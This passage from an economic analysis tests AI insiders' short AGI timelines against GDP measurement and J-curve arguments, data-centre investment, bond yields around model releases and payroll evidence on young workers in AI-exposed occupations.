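Uncounted investment would have to rise by even more to hide fast growth for a second year. The table shows how much uncounted investment would keep measured growth at 2.5%.

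| True growth | Points hidden each year | Uncounted investment in year 1 | Uncounted investment in year 3 | Year 3 as a share of measured GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 4% |
| 5% | 2.5 | $0.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 7% |
| 10% | 7.5 | $2.4 trillion | $8.1 trillion | 24% |
| 15% | 12.5 | $4.0 trillion | $14.2 trillion | 41% |

The last row uses the growth rate from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In the last two rows, firms would be putting a very large part of the economy's output into assets that don't appear in GDP.

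Uncounted investment has to keep rising to keep hiding growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that uncounted investment averaging $107 billion a year could explain why GDP growth in 2010–2017 was 0.55 points lower than before the financial crisis. But by their formula, $107 billion would hide 0.55 points for only one year. To hide that much for seven years, uncounted investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year and reach roughly $750 billion.

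The first row of the table is realistic, since it is close to the 1.6 points that Bounfour and colleagues found for 2019. The J-curve could therefore hide all the extra growth, about one point a year, that respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey expected from rapid AI progress. But hiding growth of 10% would require a bias nearly five times the largest estimate for any past year.

AI could in principle do the hidden work. Statisticians value much in-house research and software at what it costs to produce. If AI agents did research worth $100 million using $1 million of computing power, GDP might include only the $1 million. An AI company that automated its own research could therefore create a lot of value without affecting GDP much. To hide 10% growth, though, the unrecorded value would have to reach $2.4 trillion in the first year, and the research would eventually have to lead to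 products that people buy. The J-curve also doesn't affect job counts, so it couldn't hide 10% unemployment.

### Whether AGI would need the same reorganisation

Electric motors were slow to raise productivity because people had built factories around steam engines. Whether AGI would face a similar delay depends on how well it fits into firms as they are now.

Some researchers think reorganisation takes years whatever the technology. "AI isn't plug-and-play," Kristina McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Evidence from software companies, which should find AI unusually easy to adopt, supports this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output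 rose by less than coding productivity did. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

The opposing view is that AI able to do a whole remote job would need little reorganisation. Firms already send remote workers messages, give them access to files and check their results, and AI that could work in the same way would fit into these arrangements. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, it could also help with any remaining reorganisation by documenting procedures, moving data and training staff. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes the related point that AI can take part in preparing, carrying out and checking economic activity.

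Both views may be right about different systems. Chen and Stratton studied AI that writes code but leaves people to review it. AGI could also review the code, and if people trusted its reviews, the bottleneck would largely disappear. So evidence from today's tools is a good guide to the next year or two but a poor guide to a world with AGI. People could still take time to trust it, particularly where someone is legally responsible for mistakes. For example, a hospital can't let an AI system approve prescriptions just because the system is accurate.

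New firms could also avoid the problem, since they have nothing to reorganise. The better results in younger factories fit this idea. But start-ups need time to win customers from established firms, so they would probably also take several years to affect national output.

If AGI needs little reorganisation, the J-curve can hide very little of its effect. Firms would make little uncounted investment in new processes and training, so most of the extra output should appear in GDP.

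### Why an insider cannot use both arguments

An insider might predict rapid job losses because AI can replace remote workers directly. If the losses don't appear, the same person might say that firms always take years to reorganise. These two arguments assume different lags between capable AI and its economic effects.

Suppose AI that outperforms almost all people at almost all tasks arrives in January 2027, the earliest date in Amodei's 2025 forecast. His forecast about entry-level jobs extends to May 2030. The table shows what different lags would imply.

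| Time firms need | When large effects appear | Could the jobs forecast be right? | What would a lack of effects at the end of 2028 suggest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2028 | Yes | AI did not reach that level on time |
| 3 years | January 2030 | Yes, narrowly | Little, because the effects are not yet due |
| 10 years | January 2037 | No | Little |
| 30 years | January 2057 | No | Little |

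Only a lag of between about two years and three years and four months would let slow reorganisation explain a 2028 without a surge in measured productivity and still be consistent with the jobs forecast. A one-year lag is too short to explain it, and a ten-year lag would make the jobs forecast wrong however good AI becomes. If the AI arrived in January 2028 instead, the longest possible lag would be two years and four months.

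Amodei's position is close to this middle case, because he expects many of AI's effects on society to come a few years after the technology. His position is consistent but leaves little room for further delay. An insider who holds it in 2026 should expect obvious disruption by early 2030. If 2029 passes without much disruption, that insider could not reasonably explain the delay by citing the 40 years that electricity took.

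The inconsistency affects only insiders who predict rapid economic change. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2028 but says nothing about jobs or growth can consistently believe that firms will take decades to adapt. The lag may vary between jobs. A firm could replace a freelance translator in a week, while a bank might need years to replace its compliance staff. An insider who relies on that difference should expect the first losses in the jobs that are easiest to hand over to AI.

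### What the J-curve predicts for 2025–2026

If AI is in the early part of a J-curve, firms should be spending heavily on reorganisation, and measured productivity growth should be lower than it would otherwise be. Firms that adopted AI early should begin to show gains, and faster measured growth should follow across the economy.

Evidence of heavy spending on reorganisation is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), which mostly uses evidence available by June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found a steep rise in data centre investment, but GDP already counts buildings and equipment. They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Those firms are unlikely to be reorganising around it. Messer's complaint that companies are cutting costs when they should be building is also evidence against large hidden investment so far.

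Gains among early adopters are easier to find. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few US industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. That fits the J-curve, but the job cuts could themselves have raised output per worker. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted the tools at different times, so their results are better evidence of a gain from AI.

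| Prediction | Evidence in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Heavy spending on reorganisation | Little direct evidence, and most firms make little use of AI |
| Lower measured growth at first | Not visible: labour productivity has grown faster than before the pandemic |
| Gains among early adopters | Some, in a few industries and in software firms |
| Faster measured growth later | Too early to judge |

The second row is inconclusive because the payoff from earlier software investment could be offsetting a dip in measured productivity caused by AI. Carollo and colleagues think productivity has probably improved recently for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI.

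A low productivity figure can support opposite conclusions. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. By this measure, productivity grew only 0.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Frey takes this as a sign that AI's gains are missing, but a supporter of the J-curve could say that firms are still investing. If growth then rose to 3%, the supporter could say that the investment was paying off.

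Testing the J-curve argument requires a date by which the gains should appear or a direct measure of the hidden spending. The lags in *The AI Transformation Gap Index* imply that firms that began reorganising around AI agents in early 2026 should have most of their gains by mid-2029. Surveys could measure the spending by asking firms how many staff hours they devote to retraining and redesigning work because of AI. If true growth were 10% and measured growth 2.5%, those hours and similar work done by AI would have to be worth trillions of dollars a year.

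## Investment and interest rates as earlier signals

AI can raise productivity only after firms start using it, but investment and interest rates depend on what people expect, so both could move years before AGI exists. AI investment in 2026 is as high as one would expect if investors had short timelines, though other beliefs could also explain it. Interest rates give little sign that investors expect explosive growth, but economists disagree even about whether AI should raise or lower them.

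### Why spending comes first

A company that expects to sell the work of AI paralegals in 2029 needs data centres by then. It has to find a site, secure electricity and order chips well beforehand, so its spending on them enters the national accounts before any law firm becomes more productive. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes this as the usual sequence for general-purpose technologies. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and productivity and employment visibly change only after that.

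Low investment would therefore have been strong evidence against insider timelines. If AI companies and their backers were still spending at 2023 levels, either they wouldn't believe their own forecasts or nobody would lend them the money to act on those forecasts.

Spending has risen sharply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $412 billion of capital investment in 2025, equal to 1.31% of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Other counts come to nearly $450 billion, probably because they include leased equipment. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They also raised their spending plans for the year.

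| Company | Planned 2026 investment, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what the four companies spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, which would be little growth from the third.

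Company totals are a rough guide to AI investment in the United States, because they include warehouses and data centres abroad. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, uses national data instead in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He puts US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Some of that spending would have happened without the AI boom. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend was about 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

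Part of the increase also reflects higher prices. Computer prices used to fall most years, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Meanwhile, Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%. Baker thinks AI has directly taken resources, such as construction workers, from other projects.

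### What remains after subtracting imports

GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on servers and $90 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $90 million and GDP rises by $10 million. The GDP calculation subtracts imports only to remove the foreign production that the investment figure includes.

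Above-trend spending on the buildout comes to roughly $440 billion a year. Furman assumes that the United States imports about 75% of this, or $330 billion, including 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction. That leaves about $110 billion of domestic production, or 0.3% of GDP. He got the same 0.3% when he simulated the boom in the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which also allows for higher interest rates. The 0.3% is the total effect since mid-2024, so the buildout has added only about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth.

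Estimates for single years and quarters vary more. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a calculation by Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1% in the first quarter. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. The 0.73 points seem to be net of these imports, because Axios adds that the contribution would have been larger without them. The gross contribution would then be about 1.2 points. If 0.73 was the gross figure, the net contribution was only about 0.3 points.

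BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of annualised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which will probably raise the quarter's productivity figure too. But according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software added about as much to growth that quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

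| Period | Spending counted | Contribution before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Information processing equipment | 0.37 points | – |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Information processing, software and data centres | 50.2% of all growth | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | About equal to the imports | About zero |

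The first row comes from FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*, and the second from James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING. The two quarterly rows differ partly because the first includes data centre construction and power, which are mostly domestic. Imports are also erratic because a company may import chips one quarter and install them the next.

Headlines tend to use the larger numbers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is close to the gross figure for the first quarter. The larger numbers better measure how much companies are investing in AI, while the smaller ones better measure how much that investment has added to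 US output. Neither measures whether AI is useful, because a data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built even if it then stands empty.

### Railways and telecoms

By Furman's figures, the AI buildout has already passed the telecoms and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s as a share of GDP. Railways are a closer match: *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) puts the American railway boom of the 1870s at 2–3% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Columbia Business School reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that AI infrastructure could average about 2.8% of GDP over the whole buildout, more than railways at their peak.

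These comparisons slightly overstate the AI boom. Before it began, the United States was already spending more than 1% of GDP a year on computers and similar equipment, while railway companies were laying track where there had been none. If only the 1.3% above trend counts, the AI boom is still much smaller than the railway boom. Historians have had to reconstruct nineteenth-century GDP, so a difference between 2.5% and 2.8% means very little.

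Both earlier booms ended in crashes, in 1873 and 2000–2001, but left behind networks that people used for decades. A crash in AI shares would therefore not show that AI was useless. The survival of the railways did not, however, help the people who had bought railway bonds in 1872.

Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than railway track, so AI investment is more informative about timing than railway investment was. A railway investor could wait 30 years for a town to grow up around a station, but someone who buys AI chips has perhaps five years to earn the money back.

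### What investors must believe

Suppose the four largest spenders invest $730 billion a year in equipment that lasts five years, and want a 10% return. Each year's purchases must then earn about $193 billion a year after the cost of electricity and staff. Once five years' worth of equipment is running, the companies need to earn $960 billion a year. That is far more than AI earns now: OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July. The $960 billion figure is probably too high, because buildings last much longer than chips and some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

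But $960 billion is only about 3% of US GDP, and the customers are all over the world. AI that made office workers moderately more productive could plausibly earn that much, so someone who doesn't expect AGI could still find the investment worthwhile.

An investor could also fund AGI development while thinking AGI unlikely. A 10% chance of $10 trillion is worth as much on average as a certain $1 trillion, so high spending may reflect a small probability of an enormous prize. Competition makes spending an even weaker sign of how likely investors think AGI is, because Google may prefer wasting $100 billion to finding in 2030 that Microsoft has AGI and it doesn't.

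Wachter and Wachter use AI investment and industry forecasts in a model to infer what firms must expect. The model, cited in Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields (discussed below), implies high expected GDP growth, but with large uncertainty. The inference assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, which someone who suspects a bubble would deny.

The investment boom should raise belief in short timelines somewhat. For someone who thought spending on this scale was 90% likely if AGI arrives by 2030 and 45% likely if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and a 10% belief in AGI by 2030 would rise to 18%. The 45% is a guess, and anyone who sees AI as an ordinary bubble would put it higher.

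### How financing could end the boom

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction.

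AI was still improving, and none of these worries was that it had stopped. Share prices fell in the same autumn that AI produced its most impressive results in mathematics.

Financing matters more than it did two years ago because the companies can no longer easily pay for everything out of profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt, and Columbia Business School mentions private credit firms and property investors among the new sources of money. Suppose a developer plans to borrow $10 billion at 6% to build a data centre that will earn $800 million a year. Interest would cost $600 million a year, so the project would make money. If lenders get nervous and ask for 9%, interest would cost $900 million and the developer would cancel, even though the AI that would have run there is as good as before.

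A fall in investment in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence against short timelines than it might seem. Even if the fall came from a credit crunch and revealed nothing new about AI, it could still delay AGI, because companies need computing power to train and run better models.

The data-centre buildout could also confuse the other tests. Furman estimates that the buildout and the accompanying rise in share prices have together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, and unemployment would rise. Some people would blame AI for taking jobs that were lost because companies had stopped building data centres.

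### The interest-rate test

Government bonds may be a better guide to what investors expect, because they pay the same whether or not a particular AI company succeeds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test of AI timelines in an online post, which they developed into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that people who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to go without things now, so they save less or borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. If many people expect either outcome, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders, and long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise.

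The standard formula for the first case is:

real rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it in a year. An aversion of 1 means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value they put on an extra dollar, and an aversion of 2 means that it cuts the value to a quarter. With impatience of 1%, aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. If everyone were sure of 10% growth, it would be 11%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point.

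Investors are not sure that fast growth is coming. If there is a 25% chance of 10% growth and growth is otherwise 2%, expected growth is 4%, and the formula gives a rise in interest rates of 2 percentage points. This overstates the effect on a long-term bond. The bond is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes, because she is then still relatively poor, and the 75% chance of that keeps the bond's price up and its yield down. The table gives both calculations. The second assumes a ten-year bond and fast growth that starts immediately.

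| Chance of 10% growth | Rise by the simple formula, aversion 1 | Rise on a ten-year bond, aversion 1 | Rise by the simple formula, aversion 2 | Rise on a ten-year bond, aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points | 3.2 points | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 100% | 8.0 points | 8.0 points | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |

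Insiders mostly expect the fast growth to start later. If it started after four years, a 25% chance of fast growth would raise the ten-year yield by only about 1 percentage point with an aversion of 1, or 1.7 points with an aversion of 2.

Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded a little under 2% in autumn 2025. Ordinary ten-year yields have risen by about 1 percentage point since then, according to Baker. Some of that rise may be compensation for inflation, so the real yield is probably now between 2% and 3%. That is no higher than the rate the formula gives for an economy with 2% growth and no AGI.

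Taken at face value, this means investors see little chance of explosive growth within ten years. But the formula is a poor guide to the level of rates. In the 2010s, growth was about 2%, so the formula would have given 3%, but ten-year real yields were mostly below 1%. Changes in rates are more informative, and the past year's change is about the size that a 25% chance of a delayed boom would produce. Baker reports that most people attribute the change to companies competing for loans to fund AI spending, but he suspects that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher.

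### Objections to the test

Chow and colleagues accepted from the start that low rates could mean either that AGI is a long way off or that markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Markets have missed things before, and few bond traders have spent much time thinking about AGI. The usual reply is that anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the mistake. If the real yield on a 30-year bond rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, its price falls by about 18%, which is a large profit for someone who has bet against it.

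That reply is weaker here than for most mispricings. A trader has little reason to make the bet if she expects AI to kill everyone before she can spend her winnings, or expects to be rich anyway. She could still profit if other investors came to share her view before AGI arrived, but she might have to pay for years to keep the bet open. Most people who expect AGI soon would rather buy shares in a chip company. So the bond market probably reflects mainly the views of ordinary pension funds and banks, and only slightly those of people who follow AI closely.

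A more basic difficulty is that government borrowing, central banks and foreign savers also move interest rates. A wider budget deficit could raise real yields by a point even if AI had no effect, and a flight to safety could offset an equally large rise caused by AI. Economists have tried to address this by comparing countries. In later work that Andrews and Farboodi summarise, Chow and colleagues found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

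Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." People have little reason to save if AI just gives them more of what they already buy, but someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment in 2035 that adds 20 years to her life has an excellent reason to save for it.

### Bond yields around model releases

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from that of other forces is to look at the days when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern.

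They then tested whether chance could explain the change by measuring changes around random dates in the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates rarely produced a change as large, with a p-value of 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested. For a window of 30 days, the p-value was 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standard. A second method, which shifts the whole yield series forwards or backwards in time, gave weaker results for both windows.

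Andrews and Farboodi also split the releases by whether the expected date of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved closer around the release, as it did for 17 of them, or further away, as it did for the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. Investors therefore do seem to react to AI progress, but Chow and colleagues argue that news of AGI being closer should raise yields.

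With an aversion of 2, the simple formula implies that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. It is hard to see why an impressive new model would have either effect.

Another explanation is that AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, which is the explanation Kung and Paron prefer in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Dan Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some support for the savings explanation. Yields fell around the release of models that stay under their maker's control but rose around the release of models that anyone can download, whose benefits should spread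 more widely.

The size of the effect is suspicious, however. Thirty drops of about 0.1 points would add up to 3 points if they lasted, but the ten-year yield ended the period higher than it began. Either most of the drops faded after six weeks or something else pushed yields up by more than 3 points. The first seems much more likely.

Even if the pattern is real, it is small compared with the 8 percentage points or more that certainty about 10% growth would add to interest rates. If investors generally became convinced that explosive growth was about to begin, bond yields would probably still show it. But yields can't show whether investors put the chance at 5% or 15%, because the resulting difference in yields is smaller than the effect of an ordinary change in monetary policy.

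## Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Payroll records are the most direct evidence on Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, because they show each worker's age, job title and employer every month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. They find that by June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The job market for young people in these occupations has clearly worsened at ADP's clients, but how much of the change AI caused is much less clear. Even if AI caused all of it, the loss so far would be much smaller than the one Amodei described.

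### How the comparison works

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow the firms that appear in its records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They count full-time employees under 70, or 3.5 to 5 million people a month. About 30% of the records have no job title, so where possible they use the title the same worker had in another month.

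They rank occupations by exposure to GPT-4, using the half-weight rule that gave the hypothetical paralegal a score of 55%, and divide the ranking into fifths. The fifths have about the same number of occupations but different numbers of workers. In the sample used by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the workers in November 2022 and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, while home health aides are at or near the least exposed end of the ranking.

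The economists calculate the gap by comparing employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with that in the three least exposed fifths, setting both to 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, employment had fallen to about 89 in the more exposed group and risen to about 110 in the less exposed group. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, so employment in the more exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%.

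| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

The last two rows show no sign of mass job loss. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

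Young workers' base salaries have changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations. However, ADP's figures leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The Stanford lab and ADP launched the dashboard in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *'It's not going away'*). Its monthly figures are less steady than the headline gap. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June than a year earlier, according to ADP's first monthly post on the data (Richardson, *Canaries Dashboard*). In July it was 3% lower than a year earlier and had been falling year on year for 34 months, according to Richardson's next post. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months.

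Exposure seems to account for more of young men's recent losses than of young women's. The dashboard's October update shows that over the latest year, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 3.1% for men aged 22–25 and by 5.4% for women the same age. In the least exposed fifth, it rose by 1.1% for men and fell by 3.6% for women. The difference between the two fifths was 4.2 percentage points for men and 1.8 for women. The least exposed fifth is small, so these figures could easily change.

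### Why a 19% gap does not mean that 19% lost their jobs

For every 100 workers aged 22–25 in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the other three. By June 2026, those numbers were 51 and 47. The exposed group would have had to grow to 63 to keep pace with the less exposed group. The 19% gap is therefore 12 jobs for every 100 young workers in the 2022 sample. Six of those 12 reflect a decline from the 2022 level, and six reflect growth that did not occur.

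The six jobs that did disappear could have disappeared without any dismissals. Most people who were 22–25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026 and left the age group. Employment in the group falls if firms hire fewer 22-year-olds than the number of workers who turn 26 or leave their jobs.

The gap also counts some people twice. Suppose that four of the 57 had taken less exposed jobs instead, perhaps as nursing assistants or electricians. Exposed employment would fall from 57 to 53 and less exposed employment would rise from 43 to 47, so the gap would be 15%, though just as many young people would have jobs as before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that growth in less exposed occupations has offset most, but not all, of the exposed group's decline in the ADP sample. This offset helps explain how the gap can be so large while *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College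 Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

Total employment fell by 2% among 22–25-year-olds but grew by 11% among 35–40-year-olds. Occupations exposed to AI account for the difference.

### Why young workers might lose out first

Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed at ADP's clients for workers of every age. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the gap comes from slower hiring rather than dismissals. This resembles the first steps in the process Amodei described in May 2025, in which employers stop creating jobs and stop replacing people who leave.

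A hiring slowdown hurts people who don't yet have a job. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have argued that a market with little hiring and little firing could by itself explain young people's difficulties. A slowdown could also widen the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations even if AI had no effect, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, and more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18–21-year-olds. They also find that firms cut their hiring of exposed young workers by more than would be expected from this difference in starting ages.

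"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, gained through practice. A new law graduate may know the rules of evidence as well as a partner does, but the partner also knows which clients will settle. If a model can supply the rules, the firm has less reason to hire the graduate, and the partner can handle more cases.

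To test this idea, they had an AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. The result for young workers disappears after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees, so it could reflect a weak few years for graduate jobs. The result for older workers remains after the adjustment.

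Records of how people use AI provide better evidence. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people give its model Claude, which separates automating use, where the person hands over the task, from complementary use, where the person works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by both kinds of use while accounting for total use. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26–30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers' employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations with more of it.

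Weakness in graduate jobs for some unrelated reason would not easily explain why the losses track the use of AI to automate work so closely. But the index covers only one company's users, and the main results use a version from March 2025, after much of the decline had already happened. Firms that had stopped hiring juniors for other reasons might have handed more junior work to Claude, so the drop in hiring could have caused some of the automation. The result is nearly as strong (8 points) with versions from September 2025 to April 2026, but those also came after much of the decline.

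### Rival explanations

AI's effect on employment is hard to isolate in a study that starts in November 2022, because other conditions were changing around then. Interest rates had been rising since March, technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and many office workers had started working from home. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that it is a mistake to diagnose AI as the cause of weak employment among young workers.

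Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several alternative explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how many percentage points lower young workers' employment growth was in the most exposed fifth. Their preferred sample follows firms from 2018 to include several years before ChatGPT.

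| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for **interest rates** barely changes the result, because the occupations that suffer most when rates rise tend to be in fields such as construction, which have low AI exposure. But the adjustment is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures their effect on industries that make goods, so it could miss the damage that higher rates did to software companies and start-ups in 2022. The gap has kept widening long after the Federal Reserve's rate peaked, which is probably stronger evidence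 against this explanation.

Over-hiring in technology does not explain the gap either. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. These results also weaken the related theory that a 2022 change in US tax law caused the gap by making software development more expensive.

**Remote work**, which might make junior staff harder to train and so less attractive to hire, accounts for little of the gap in the ADP data. The gap also appears in jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. A study using other data reaches the opposite conclusion about remote work.

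Of the three adjustments, the one for the share of workers with degrees reduces the gap most. It cuts the gap by about half in the preferred sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. With all three adjustments, the preferred estimate is 8 points slower growth, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 points slower to 3 points faster. That range includes both no effect and the full unadjusted gap.

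The interval is wide because exposure and education are hard to separate. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are no low-exposure graduate jobs to compare with high-exposure ones. The right adjustment also depends on what caused the decline. Adjusting for education correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI if pandemic schooling left recent graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also find that, among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones have lost young workers while the less exposed ones have gained them, so problems with graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

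### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Early in the pandemic, when restaurants closed and office staff worked from home, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed group, by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points, of which 13 reversed the pandemic gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this reversal was complete by November 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the other 17 points.

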